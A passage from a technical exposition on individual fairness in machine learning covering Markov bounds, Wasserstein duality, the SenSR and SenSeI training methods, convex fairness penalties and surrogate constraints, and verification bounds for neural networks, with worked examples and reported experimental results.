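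The greater drawback is that an average can hide bad treatment of a few people. Markov's inequality limits how many there could be. For any nonnegative quantity and any positive t, the share of people for whom the quantity is at least t is at most the average divided by t. If the share were larger, those people alone would push the average above its stated value.

For a network that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, Wicker and colleagues calculate an upper bound of 0.042 on distributional unfairness, the lowest in their main comparison of training methods. By Markov's inequality, up to 0.042/0.5 = 8.4% of people in any population the bound covers could still face a gap of 0.5 or more. An average gap of 0.042 could mean a gap of 0.042 for everyone, or a gap of 0.5 for 8.4% of people and none for the rest. To guarantee that at most 1% face a gap that large, the average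 would have to be at most 0.005.

The true share may be far below this limit. The first score's average of 0.15 would allow 30% of the observed applicants to face a gap of 0.5 or more, but none of them does. Yurochkin and Sun use the same inequality to show that a model satisfying their definition is individually fair to "most" people, with a tolerance that depends on how many people "most" has to include.

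If 5% of the population face a gap of 0.8 and everyone else faces none, the average gap is only 0.04. The people with large gaps could also all belong to one group. Wicker and colleagues check for one such pattern by comparing the average local unfairness of men and women. For the networks they trained with the strictest fairness term, the difference was zero to three decimal places on all three data sets tested. This does not rule out large gaps in smaller groups, or in groups the data do not record.

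One alternative is to count people instead of averaging their gaps. Ehyaei and colleagues report the share of people for whom someone within a given distance gets a different decision. When a model gives only yes-or-no answers, local unfairness is either 0 or 1 and its average equals this share, so an average of 0.042 means that 4.2% of people have someone similar who gets the opposite decision. With scores, a developer could count the people whose local unfairness exceeds the tolerance, but a gap just above the tolerance would count the same as one of 0.9.

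Yurochkin and Sun's definition compares similar individuals, so they maintain that it is still an individual notion of fairness, but its guarantee concerns the population. If Ana learns that a lender's model has a distributional unfairness of at most 0.042, she still doesn't know whether she is among the 8.4%. To find out, she needs the lender to calculate her local unfairness.

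## Training against the worst nearby population

It is hard to train a model to satisfy a fairness definition that covers whole populations, because infinitely many populations fall within a shift budget and the worst one can change whenever training adjusts the model's parameters. Yurochkin and colleagues, and later Yurochkin and Sun, solve this with duality, a mathematical result that replaces the search over populations with a single number and a separate search for each person.

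### From a budget to a price

Call whatever the worst case maximises the gain from moving a person from features x to features y. It could be the model's loss at y, the local unfairness at y or the score gap |f(x) − f(y)|. The duality result is that the largest average gain within a budget γ equals

the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of: λγ + the average over observed people x of max over y of [gain − λ · d(x, y)].

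λ is the dual variable, a penalty per unit of movement that replaces the limit on total movement. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, proved this duality for gains that depend only on y, such as a loss. Yurochkin and Sun proved it for score gaps.

Half of the proof is short. Take any price λ and any way of moving people that stays within the budget. The budget minus the average distance is then at least zero, so

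average gain ≤ average gain + λ(γ − average distance) = λγ + average of (gain − λ · distance).

The right-hand side can only grow if we instead move each person to the point, at any distance, that maximizes their gain minus the penalty for moving. Each λ ≥ 0 therefore gives an upper bound on the worst case, and minimizing over λ gives the lowest of these bounds.

The other half shows that the lowest bound is exact. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) starts from a graph of the worst case against the budget. A larger budget allows more damage but with diminishing returns, because part of the population can follow the best plan for a small budget while the rest follow the best plan for a large one. A straight line can therefore touch the graph at the budget γ and lie on or above it everywhere else. The slope of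 this line is the penalty per unit of movement that makes the bound exact. With that penalty subtracted, no other amount of movement does more damage than γ, so the limit is no longer needed. Without a shared limit, one person's move has no effect on anyone else's, and the problem splits into one search per person.

The four applicants at 0, 1, 2 and 3 provide a check. Their score is 0.2 up to position 2.4, rises to 0.8 at 2.6 and stays there. Under Yurochkin and Sun's definition, with partners an average of 0.5 away, the worst average gap worked out by hand was 0.375. The middle columns of this table show each applicant's largest gap minus the charge:

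| Price λ | λ × 0.5 | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.600 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.390 |
| 0.375 | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The total is the second column plus the average of the next four. For example, with a penalty of 0.3 per unit of distance, pairing the applicant at 1 with a partner at 2.6 gives a gap of 0.6 and a penalty of 0.48. For the applicant at 0, the same gap would carry a penalty of 0.78, which is more than the gap itself, so the worst case uses an identical partner instead.

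The lowest total is 0.375, as expected. The multiplier is also 0.375, but only by coincidence. It measures how much the worst case would grow per extra unit of average distance. With an average distance of 0.4 instead of 0.5, the multiplier would still be 0.375, but the worst case would be 0.3375. If the gain is local unfairness and the budget is 0.1, the best multiplier is about 0.545 and the formula gives 0.327, the distributional value found earlier for this score.

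Blanchet and Murthy assume that the distance between two people is zero only if they are identical. Fair distances usually violate this assumption because they assign zero distance to a change of name or gender. Ehyaei and colleagues point out the problem and prove a version of the formula for their own fair distances. The proof by Zhang and colleagues also allows such changes, but they show that the formula can fail when the budget is zero. If everyone is right at the edge of a jump in the score, any positive budget is enough to move them all across it, while a budget of zero moves nobody. The formula gives the full jump in both cases.

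### The two algorithms

The method of Yurochkin and colleagues is called SenSR, short for Sensitive Subspace Robustness. It trains the model on people whom it has moved to where the model does worst. The gain is the loss, and the charge is on the squared fair distance. The algorithm repeats four steps until the results settle:

1. Draw a small random batch of people, with their features x and recorded outcomes.
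2. For each person, search for the features x* with the largest value of loss − λ · d(x, x*)², keeping the recorded outcome fixed.
3. Replace λ with λ − step size × (γ − average squared distance moved), or with zero if the result is negative.
4. Change the model's parameters slightly to reduce the average loss on the moved people.

Suppose an applicant named Ana repaid her loan. Step 2 looks for someone similar to her whom the model scores as low as possible, such as a copy of Ana with a different name. Step 4 then raises that person's score. Step 3 keeps the average movement near the budget by increasing the penalty on movement if people moved too far on average, so that they move less in the next round.

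Yurochkin and Sun's method, SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), trains on the original people and adds a penalty for unfairness. Its steps are:

1. Draw a small random batch in the same way.
2. For each person x, search for the partner x′ with the largest value of |f(x) − f(x′)| − λ · d(x, x′).
3. Update λ as in SenSR, using the average distance to the partners and multiplying the step size by the fairness weight α.
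4. Change the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss on the original people plus α times the average gap between them and their partners.

In the example with four applicants, a penalty weight of 0.3 produces partners at distances of 0, 1.6, 0.6 and 0.6. Their average of 0.7 is above the limit of 0.5, so step 3 raises the weight. At a weight of 0.5, the average distance is 0.3, so the weight falls. It then hovers around 0.375, and the applicant at 1 has a distant partner in some rounds and an identical one in others.

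Unlike the formulas, the software for Yurochkin and Sun's experiments squares both the fair distance and the gap, and it measures the gap between the network's raw outputs, before the network converts them to probabilities. Squaring the gap penalizes large gaps more heavily. Both methods search in two stages, first along the directions that the fair distance ignores, and then in all directions, using the current weight on the fair distance.

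### Separating accuracy from fairness

SenSR's loss mixes accuracy with fairness because it depends on recorded outcomes. SenSeI's penalty depends only on scores, so inaccuracy affects only the other term in its training objective.

The difference matters most when the data are biased. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of men and women with identical credit records, where 80% of the men and 40% of the women repaid. The fair distance ignores gender, and the loss is the squared error. The most accurate model scores men at 0.8 and women at 0.4, with an average loss of 0.20.

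Changing an applicant's gender uses none of SenSR's budget, so SenSR can do it even when the budget is zero. In the worst case, everyone who repaid gets the lower score, for a loss of 0.36, and everyone who defaulted gets the higher one, for a loss of 0.64. Since 60% of the applicants repaid, the average worst-case loss is 0.472. A model that scores everyone at 0.6 has a loss of 0.24 no matter whose gender is changed. Any gap between men's and women's scores increases the worst-case loss, so training with SenSR gives everyone a score of 0.6 at every budget.

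SenSeI minimises the ordinary loss plus α times the gap, and the best scores depend on α:

| Fairness weight α | Men's score | Women's score | Gap | Ordinary loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| 0.2 or more | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 |

Yurochkin and Sun saw the same pattern when they trained small networks on artificial data with two features, one of which the fair distance ignored. As they raised the fairness weight, SenSeI's decision boundary turned gradually from the most accurate position to the fair one. SenSR's boundary was at the fair position even with a budget of zero.

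This flexibility is not always desirable, because a lender could stop at α = 0.1, halve the gap and describe the result as fairness training. SenSR does not allow that compromise here, although in other cases, such as the four applicants, it can rank an unfair model above a fair one.

### Results on income, comments and biographies

The income experiment used census records of 45,222 people to predict whether each earned at least $50,000 a year. Differences in gender, in race, or along the direction that best predicts gender from the other features did not count toward the fair distance. Yurochkin and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden units on ten random splits of the data. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on high earners and low earners, because only a quarter of the people had high incomes.

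The test of individual fairness measured how often the model made the same prediction for two copies of a person, identical except that one was a husband and the other a wife. A second test used four copies covering both genders and two racial categories. The gender gap in the table is the typical difference in accuracy between men and women in the same income bracket. "Projection" means removing the sensitive directions from the features before ordinary training. Adversarial debiasing is a group-fairness method that trains a second model to guess the protected attribute from the main model's output, and trains the main model to prevent this.

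| | Balanced accuracy | Husband/wife consistency | Gender and race consistency | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 82.9% | 84.8% | 86.5% | 0.179 |
| Projection | 82.7% | 86.8% | 100% | 0.145 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 81.5% | 80.7% | 84.1% | 0.082 |
| SenSR | 78.9% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 0.068 |
| SenSeI, α = 40 | 76.8% | 94.5% | 96.3% | 0.043 |

SenSR lowered balanced accuracy by 4 points and cut the share of people whose prediction changed when their marital role was switched between husband and wife from 15.2% to 6.6%. Projection guarantees perfect consistency on gender and race because the model receives neither as input, but it did little to make predictions consistent across marital roles, which also reveal gender. Adversarial debiasing halved the gender gap but made individual consistency worse.

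The case for SenSeI over SenSR is weak here. SenSeI lost 2.1 points more accuracy than SenSR and did worse on gender and race. Its 1.1-point lead on the husband/wife test is smaller than the 1.2-point standard error in SenSR's result. Yurochkin and Sun also copied SenSR's figures from the earlier paper rather than rerunning it, and the two methods had different settings, including 200,000 training steps for SenSeI and 12,000 for SenSR. The choice of distance seems to matter more than the choice of method, since Mukherjee and colleagues gained more on the husband/wife test by improving the distance alone.

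Yurochkin and Sun ran both methods themselves on two text problems. In one, a network had to identify toxic comments from an online discussion data set. They replaced the identity word in a comment with each of 50 identity words, such as "gay", "straight" and "muslim", and counted the comment as consistent only if the network classified all 50 versions the same way. A random 25 of the words were available in training. The budget was zero, so the methods searched only along free directions.

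In the other, a network chose among 28 occupations using about 400,000 online biographies. Here the test swapped male and female pronouns, titles and names. For both problems, the researchers used ten random splits and a fairness weight of 5. They also tested counterfactual logit pairing, a simpler method that penalises the gap between the network's logits for a text and for a copy with a randomly chosen swap.

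| | Comments: balanced accuracy | Comments: consistency | Biographies: balanced accuracy | Biographies: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80.7% | 62.1% | 84.2% | 94.2% |
| SenSR | 79.4% | 72.9% | 84.2% | 97.6% |
| Counterfactual logit pairing | 79.5% | 76.3% | 84.1% | 97.4% |
| SenSeI | 79.1% | 77.3% | 84.3% | 97.7% |

On the biographies, fairness rose with no loss of accuracy. Yurochkin and Sun suggest that ignoring gender can help a model avoid false clues about occupation. On the comments, all three methods clearly beat ordinary training and lost less than two points of accuracy. Their ranking is less certain, because each method's consistency has a reported uncertainty of more than four points. Random swaps did nearly as well as SenSeI's search for the worst partner, but they need a list of swaps, which is hard to write for data like the census records. Even with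 SenSeI, 22.7% of the comments got a different verdict for at least one of the 50 words.

The tests resemble the training in all three experiments. The fair distance for the comments came from swapping identity words, and the one for the biographies came from swapping pronouns. The results show that the methods remove the kinds of unfairness they target, but give little evidence about other kinds. Yurochkin and colleagues had already found in their experiment on names and sentiment that a distance can fit its own test too closely.

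### What the search can miss

The duality formula requires the best y for each person. Finding it is hard when the model is a neural network, so both methods approximate it with a gradient search, which starts at the person's own features and takes small steps up the slope of the gain minus the distance penalty. In the income experiment, SenSeI took 50 steps along the directions that carry no penalty, then 50 more in all directions.

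The search can fail badly on the score for the four applicants, who are all on flat stretches where a tiny step in either direction leaves the score unchanged. If it starts exactly where they are, it has no slope to follow, so it gives each applicant an identical partner and a gap of zero. Because nobody has moved, the weight on distance falls to zero, but this doesn't create a slope. The penalty stays at zero and has no effect on training, although its true value is 0.375. Starting from several random points would help in one dimension, but much less with hundreds of features.

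Real networks are seldom completely flat, and the results above show that the search finds a lot of unfairness. But how well the search works depends on its settings. Yurochkin and colleagues observed that SenSR may fail to reduce unfairness if the steps along the free directions are too small, but that such failures are easy to notice during training and to correct.

If a search finds partners within the distance limit, their average gap is a lower bound on the true worst case. The duality formula gives an upper bound at each value of the multiplier only if every person's maximum is exact. With partners found by a search, the formula's total can be above or below the true worst case, so a low penalty at the end of training doesn't guarantee that the worst case is small. The statistical guarantees in both papers apply to the exact worst case, not to the value that a gradient search finds.

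Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, also object that fairness training in general can reduce bias in particular tests but rarely comes with a formal guarantee for all inputs. They cite an earlier attempt to verify 25 neural networks from three prediction tasks, which proved 19 unfair and none fair, and was inconclusive for the other 6. Their alternative starts from a network that a verifier has proved fair and changes it only in ways that provably keep it fair. The guarantee covers every possible input, but only for pairs of people who differ only in sensitive attributes, so it would not cover Ana and Tom, whose incomes and working hours also differ.

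### Later work

Penalties and adversarial training are still among the main approaches in the 2026 review by Benítez-Peña and colleagues. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) uses a penalty in a setting where people change their features to get a better decision, partly by imitating others. Its training objective has the same form as SenSeI's, a loss plus a weighted fairness penalty, but the penalty is the average gap between the scores people get with their altered features and the scores that others within a fixed fair distance get with their original features. This average can be calculated exactly, without a gradient search, but it leaves out hypothetical partners, who may be the ones that reveal the unfairness.

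Ehyaei and colleagues keep the worst-case approach but change how the distance between people is measured. They start from a causal model of how the features influence one another. In one of their examples, gender affects education, and both affect income. A man with an education of 1 and an income of 1 (in arbitrary units) would have an education of 0 and an income of −2 if he were a woman with the same talents. These two people are 4 units apart if we add up the differences in education and income, but the causal distance between them is zero.

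They tested the method with logistic regression on census data, criminal-justice data from Florida and artificial data, using 100 random seeds. On all three, compared with ordinary training, the method reduced the share of people for whom someone similar got a different decision, and it slightly lowered accuracy. This supports training against the worst nearby population as a general strategy, but it isn't a replication of the earlier results, because the comparison did not include SenSR or SenSeI. Any benefit also depends on the causal model being right. Wicker and colleagues have since used SenSR as a baseline on census data.

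Commercial moderation software still scores sentences differently when only an identity word changes. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of content moderation services, compared such sentences. Averaged over the services, "Being Asian is fun" had a toxicity score of 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33, while "Being Jewish is fun" had 0.40 and "Being Christian is fun" 0.36. The differences favour the minority group in the first pair and the majority group in the second.

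## Convex fairness penalties for simple models

In a linear model, each score is a weighted sum of a person's features, so a short formula gives the exact largest score gap between similar people. This avoids a gradient search for the similar person whose score differs most. The formula is convex, so it can go directly into the training loss.

For harder cases, researchers use convex approximations, a term that covers both outer bounds and convex surrogates. An outer bound, such as a box drawn around everyone similar to Ana, encloses every possibility, so it can support a guarantee. A convex surrogate is a quantity that is easier to optimize and usually rises and falls with the one researchers care about. It makes training practical, but a low value guarantees nothing unless someone has proved a link between the two quantities.

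### Constraints that are already convex

The inequality of Dwork and colleagues is already convex when the unknowns are the scores themselves, so it needs no approximation. If two lists of scores for the same people keep the gap between every two people's scores within the fair distance, so does the average of the lists. Minimising the expected loss is then a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

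Suppose Ana and Eva repaid their loans and Tom defaulted. Ana is 0.2 from Tom and 0.3 from Eva, and Tom and Eva are 0.5 apart. A lender approves each of them with a probability equal to their score and wants as few wrong decisions as possible. Without a fairness constraint, scores of 1 for Ana and Eva and 0 for Tom produce no errors. With the constraint, the lowest expected number of errors is 0.8, for example with scores of 0.7 for Ana, 1 for Eva and 0.5 for Tom.

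For 1,000 people, the programme has 1,000 unknown scores and 999,000 inequalities, two for each pair. It scores only the people on the list, and Dwork and colleagues treat extending the scores to others as a further problem. A fair extension exists whenever the fair distance obeys the triangle inequality (going from one person to another via a third is never shorter than going directly). Each listed person's score is added to their distance from the newcomer, and the newcomer gets the smallest of these sums, capped at 1. A newcomer who is 0.1 from Ana, 0.25 from Tom and 0.3 from Eva gets 0.75. This rule keeps all gaps within the limit, but it is not designed to predict whether the newcomer will repay.

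Training a model with weights avoids the problem, because the weights apply to anyone. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, train linear and logistic models with a penalty on pairs of people from different groups. Their individual penalty is the average over all such pairs of

similarity of outcomes × (wᵀx − wᵀx′)².

Here w is the list of weights and wᵀx is the weighted sum of the features x. For yes-or-no outcomes, the similarity is 1 if the two people had the same outcome and 0 otherwise. The penalty squares each gap before averaging, so gaps in opposite directions cannot cancel. Two pairs with gaps of +0.4 and −0.4 have an individual penalty of 0.16. The group penalty in the same paper averages before squaring, so it is 0 for these pairs.

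This notion of similarity depends on recorded outcomes instead of a fair distance, so any bias in the records carries over into the penalty. The penalty also ignores pairs within a group and people who are not in the data. Berk and colleagues used only a random sample of pairs, partly because their solver became unstable with many more. A developer can avoid this problem by multiplying out the squares, which turns the penalty into wᵀQw, where Q is a matrix that can be computed once, however many pairs there are.

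Berk and colleagues measured how much accuracy models lost on six data sets as the weight on the fairness penalty increased. On data about Florida defendants and Taiwanese credit card users, they could reduce individual unfairness with almost no loss of accuracy up to a point, after which the error rose sharply. On the other four, accuracy fell at a roughly steady rate as fairness improved. In every case, a large enough weight gave everyone the same score.

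Rothblum and Yona's original constraint limits the share of pairs whose predictions differ by more than a fair distance plus a small slack. Their convex constraint instead caps the average excess over the distance. Meeting the cap guarantees the original limit if the cap equals the permitted share times the slack. For example, if at most 10% of pairs may exceed the distance by more than 0.1, the cap is 0.01. If more than 10% of pairs did so, those pairs alone would push the average excess above 0.01.

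The cap also rules out some acceptable models. For example, a model in which 5% of pairs are over by 0.5 meets the original limit, but its average excess of 0.025 is above the cap. Rothblum and Yona can guarantee only that the trained model will be about as accurate as the best one under a much stricter limit, such as at most 0.5% of pairs over by more than 0.005.

They also prove that fairness on the training pairs carries over to the population, with a small margin added to both the share and the slack. In their bound, halving both margins requires 16 times as many people. Very small groups remain unprotected. The S-shaped curve of logistic models makes the constraint non-convex again, so they have to work in a much larger space of features, and the computing time grows exponentially with the steepness of the curve.

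### The exact penalty for a linear score

For a linear score and a Mahalanobis distance, we can calculate the worst-case score gap over all pairs of similar people, including hypothetical ones. Let f(x) = wᵀx, and let M be the matrix of the fair distance. Assume for now that any two people with different features are a positive distance apart, so M has an inverse, S. If two people differ by v, the gap between their scores is |wᵀv|, and they are similar if vᵀMv ≤ δ².

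Let R be the symmetric matrix whose square is M, and let u = Rv. In these new units, two people are similar when the length of u is at most δ, and the gap is |(R⁻¹w)ᵀu|. The product of two vectors is at most the product of their lengths, and it reaches that maximum when they point the same way. The length of R⁻¹w is √(wᵀSw), so

I(x, δ) = δ · √(wᵀSw).

The right-hand side does not depend on the person x, so everyone has the same local unfairness, and local, global and distributional fairness coincide for any shift budget. Yurochkin and Sun's definition, which limits the average distance to the partners, also gives this value, because each unit of distance produces the same gap for every person.

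Suppose the features are income and savings, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.8, and S is their covariance matrix:

S = [1, 0.8; 0.8, 1].

This choice makes common differences count for less than unusual ones. Someone with both more income and more savings than Ana is closer to her than someone with more income and less savings. With weights w = (1, −1) and δ = 0.1,

wᵀSw = 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4, and 0.1 × √0.4 ≈ 0.063.

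The similar person whose score differs most from Ana's has about 0.032 more income and 0.032 less savings, or the reverse. With w = (1, 1), the worst gap is 0.19, three times as large, because similar people tend to differ in the same direction on both features. Opposite weights largely cancel such differences.

The penalty α · δ · √(wᵀSw) is convex in w because it is a constant times the length of a vector, and the length of the average of two vectors never exceeds the average of their lengths. Adding it to a convex loss, such as squared error or logistic loss, therefore keeps the whole problem convex.

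In logistic regression, the probability for a score s is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). Its slope is never more than 1/4, so a gap of 0.063 in the score becomes at most 0.016 in probability. The gap is almost exactly that large for someone with a score near 0, but only about 0.003 for someone with a score of 3 (a probability of 95%). The three definitions no longer coincide, and the exact worst gap in probability is not a convex function of w. But a quarter of the formula, δ√(wᵀSw)/4, is a convex upper bound on the gap under all three definitions.

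The formula assumes that features can take any value. In practice, savings can only fall so far, so the worst-case similar person may not exist for someone already near that limit. The formula is then only an upper bound.

It also doesn't constrain yes-or-no decisions. If a lender approves everyone with a score above zero, halving the weights and the intercept (the constant the model adds to every score) halves the worst gap without changing a single decision. The lender will still reject an applicant just below the cut-off and approve similar applicants just above it.

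### When a sensitive direction costs nothing

Some differences between people usually don't count toward a fair distance, and M then has no inverse. If moving along a direction v adds nothing to the distance, a person's features can change by tv for any number t and the person still counts as similar. The score changes by t × wᵀv, which has no limit unless wᵀv = 0. The weights must therefore make the score constant along v.

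In the earlier example, the distance ignored gender and the direction (0.6, 0.8) in income and weekly hours. A linear model with finite unfairness must give gender a weight of zero, and its other two weights must satisfy 0.6w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 0, so they equal c(0.8, −0.6) for some number c. The score then changes by c for each unit of fair distance, and the worst gap is δ|c|.

These conditions are linear equations, so training remains convex. For a linear model, they have the same effect as removing the ignored directions from the data before training, so the model cannot use those directions however small the fairness weight is.

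Letting gender change by any amount is stricter than necessary, since a feature coded as 0 or 1 can change by only 1. With a tolerance of 0.05, a model could give gender a weight of up to 0.05 if the two people differed only in gender. A developer who considers that acceptable can handle the sensitive feature separately by adding the absolute value of its weight to the worst gap from the other features, and the sum is still convex.

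### Surrogates for group constraints

Limits on each group's rate of positive decisions are harder to impose, even on linear models. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, for example, supports an 80% rule, which requires one group's rate to be at least 80% of the other's. A small change in the model's weights usually changes nobody's decision, so the rates stay flat and then jump as the weights change, which makes the constraint non-convex.

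Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, replace the rates with a covariance:

the average of (z − z̄) · wᵀx.

Here z is 1 for members of one group and 0 for everyone else, z̄ is its average, and wᵀx is positive for people the model approves. The covariance is proportional to the difference between the two groups' average values of wᵀx. Limiting its size requires two linear inequalities, which are easy to add to logistic regression or a support vector machine. In experiments on census and bank-marketing data, tighter limits brought the approval rates closer together, often with little loss of accuracy. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that they observed this relationship between the limits and approval rates but did not derive it.

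Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show how badly the surrogate can fail. The problem is visible with four applicants in each of two groups:

| | Scores, group A | Scores, group B | Difference in average score | Approved, A | Approved, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| All scores raised by 2 | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
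| All scores lowered by 2 | −1, −1, −1, −5 | −3, −3, −3, 1 | 0 | 0% | 25% |

All three models have a covariance of zero, the surrogate's ideal value, but none has equal approval rates. Raising or lowering every score by the same amount changes who is approved without changing the covariance. Lohaus and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so the constraint does not restrict the intercept.

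The original model in the table balances three mildly positive scores with one very negative score. Flexible models can meet the limit this way. In a test with 1,000 people from the census data, Lohaus and colleagues found that tightening the limit had no effect on the gap in approval rates when the model was complex. Tightening it reduced the gap only when strong regularisation (a penalty on complexity) kept the model simple.

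A limit on the covariance can also reject a model with equal approval rates. If half of group A score 3 and half −1, while half of group B score 1 and half −3, both groups have an approval rate of 50%. Their average scores still differ by 2, so the covariance is not close to zero. This is a counterexample to Zafar and colleagues' claim that the covariance will be close to zero in a large enough sample if approval rates are equal.

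The approval gap can be bounded, but the bounds can be too loose to use. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) derives Zafar and colleagues' constraint by bounding each yes-or-no decision with straight lines. Suppose all scores lie between −10 and 10 and the approval rates may differ by at most 0.2. The bounds then require the difference in average score to be at most −8 and at least 8, which is impossible. The paper lets the developer choose the limit instead, but any limit that can be met no longer guarantees that the approval gap stays within the allowed amount.

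Lohaus and colleagues found the same problem in a later method that combines a convex upper bound with a concave lower bound. On their example data, no linear model could satisfy both bounds unless the permitted gap was more than 1.13, although approval rates cannot differ by more than 1.

Their own method, SearchFair, uses a surrogate only to steer the training. It adds a convex approximation of the signed gap to the loss, so that a larger weight pushes the model further towards favouring one group. They prove that, under mild conditions, the true gap changes continuously with this weight. If the model favours group A at one weight and group B at another, some weight in between must give a gap of zero, and a search can find it by measuring the actual approval rates. The guarantee holds up to sampling error, but it covers only group fairness.

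### Constrained training since 2025

Some recent methods give up convexity to stay closer to the original constraint. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, replace each yes-or-no decision with a steep, smooth curve between 0 and 1, and set a hard limit on the resulting gap instead of a penalty. If the curve's value for every person is within 0.02 of their actual decision and the surrogate rates differ by at most 0.05, the true rates differ by at most 0.09. (The paper's theorem counts the 0.02 only once, but the errors in the two groups can add up.)

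A developer can check the condition about the curve only after training, when they could just as easily count the approvals. Lohaus and colleagues had made the same objection to an earlier guarantee for linear surrogates. Still, the steep curves worked well in experiments on census and law-school data. Models trained with an ordinary sigmoid fell well short of the required ratio of approval rates, while those trained with a curve 50 times as steep matched it closely. Accuracy on the census data was 81.4% with an 80% rule. When the researchers added a second fairness constraint, it was 75.7%, about the same as predicting a low income for everyone.

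*Learning with Statistical Equality Constraints* (Barthakur and Chamon, 2025) studies requirements that two rates be exactly equal. Developers often allow a small difference instead, which can change the trained model in ways that are hard to predict. In convex problems, a hard constraint and a well-chosen penalty lead to the same solution, but this can fail for neural networks. Barthakur and Chamon prove that it nearly holds for sufficiently flexible models, with an error that depends on the model, the sample size and how hard the constraint is to meet. Their method adjusts the penalty's weight during training and lets it become negative, since the rates may differ in either direction. The proof assumes that constraints change smoothly enough with the scores. Approval counts do not, so applying the proof to approval rates again requires a surrogate.

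Another approach builds the constraint into the network. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar, 2026) introduces a "fairness layer" that replaces a batch of scores with the closest batch that satisfies a set of linear constraints. If two equally large groups have average scores of 0.6 and 0.4 and the permitted difference is 0.1, the layer lowers every score in the first group by 0.05 and raises every score in the second by 0.05. The constraint then holds exactly for the batch. For small batches, a variant controls the average violation over a long series of predictions.

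The guarantee covers average scores, which Troxell and colleagues use as convex stand-ins for approval rates. Enforcing it can conflict with individual fairness. For example, the layer can change the scores of two applicants with identical records, one from each group, from 0.5 each to 0.45 and 0.55. An applicant's score can also depend on who else is in the batch.

*Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) applies a convex constraint to the training data instead. Boosting combines many simple models and gives more weight to examples that the earlier ones got wrong. The method keeps these weights balanced between groups, for instance by giving men who repaid about the same total weight as women who repaid. The paper proves how much this can slow learning, and states that balanced weights do not guarantee a fair model.

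For neural networks, training may not even produce a model that satisfies the chosen constraint. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed the available training algorithms and found none with guarantees for the general problem. That problem requires estimating both the loss and the constraints from random samples, handling inequality as well as equality constraints, and working with functions that are neither convex nor smooth. Each existing proof leaves out at least one of these difficulties. The benchmark therefore compares three algorithms empirically on US census data. Its constraints limit differences in average loss between groups, which are easier to train with than differences in approval rates. A network that satisfies these constraints may still approve the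 groups at different rates.

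## Bounding one person's unfairness in a neural network

For a linear score, the largest score gap between similar people is δ√(wᵀSw) anywhere in the population. The slope of a neural network's score can vary from place to place, so it has no such formula. The gradient searches in SenSR and SenSeI give only a lower bound on a person's local unfairness. An upper bound requires enclosing the network, the set of similar people, or both in something simpler.

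A network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the total. Common activation functions include ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, and the sigmoid used in logistic regression. Without activation functions, the network would be linear and the formula would apply.

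### Checking every pair at once

Benussi and colleagues bound the gap for all pairs of similar people at once. They use two copies of the network, one for each person in a pair, and look for the two sets of features that make the outputs differ most while the fair distance stays within the threshold. They express this as a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

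To bound the activation functions with straight lines, they cut the range of each unit's input into pieces on which the function curves only one way. On each piece, one line lies above the function and another below it. Between 0 and 2, for example, the sigmoid curves downwards, so the line joining its end points lies below it and the tangent at the middle lies above it. The lower line is 0.04 below the sigmoid at the middle. Cutting the piece in two reduces this gap to 0.012 or less at the middle of each half. A 0-or-1 variable for each piece indicates whether the unit's input falls there. ReLU already consists of two straight pieces, so it needs no approximation.

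The fair distance needs enclosing too. For a Mahalanobis distance, the people similar to an applicant fill an ellipsoid, and Benussi and colleagues draw a box around it, turned to line up with the ellipsoid's own axes. The half-width along each axis is δ divided by the square root of the weight that the distance gives to that axis. (Their final statement of the programme prints the threshold squared, which would make the box too small for thresholds below 1. Their derivation has it right.)

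Every real pair of similar people satisfies these looser constraints, so the maximum under them is an upper bound on global unfairness. A solver finds this maximum by fixing some of the 0-or-1 unknowns, bounding what the rest could achieve, and discarding combinations that cannot beat the best one so far. It has a valid upper bound at every moment, so it can stop early, but the bound is then higher. In the worst case, the time to finish grows exponentially with the number of unknowns.

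Benussi and colleagues gave the solver three minutes per network. The bounds were below 1 even for networks with two layers of up to 2,048 units, but they rose with network size, probably because the solver could tighten them less in the time allowed. They also tested smaller networks trained without the sensitive features. At a threshold of 0.25, every one had a bound above 0.5. Two similar people whose outputs differ by more than 0.5 must fall on opposite sides of a 50% cut-off. These are upper bounds, so they don't prove that such pairs exist, but removing the sensitive features did not secure a useful guarantee.

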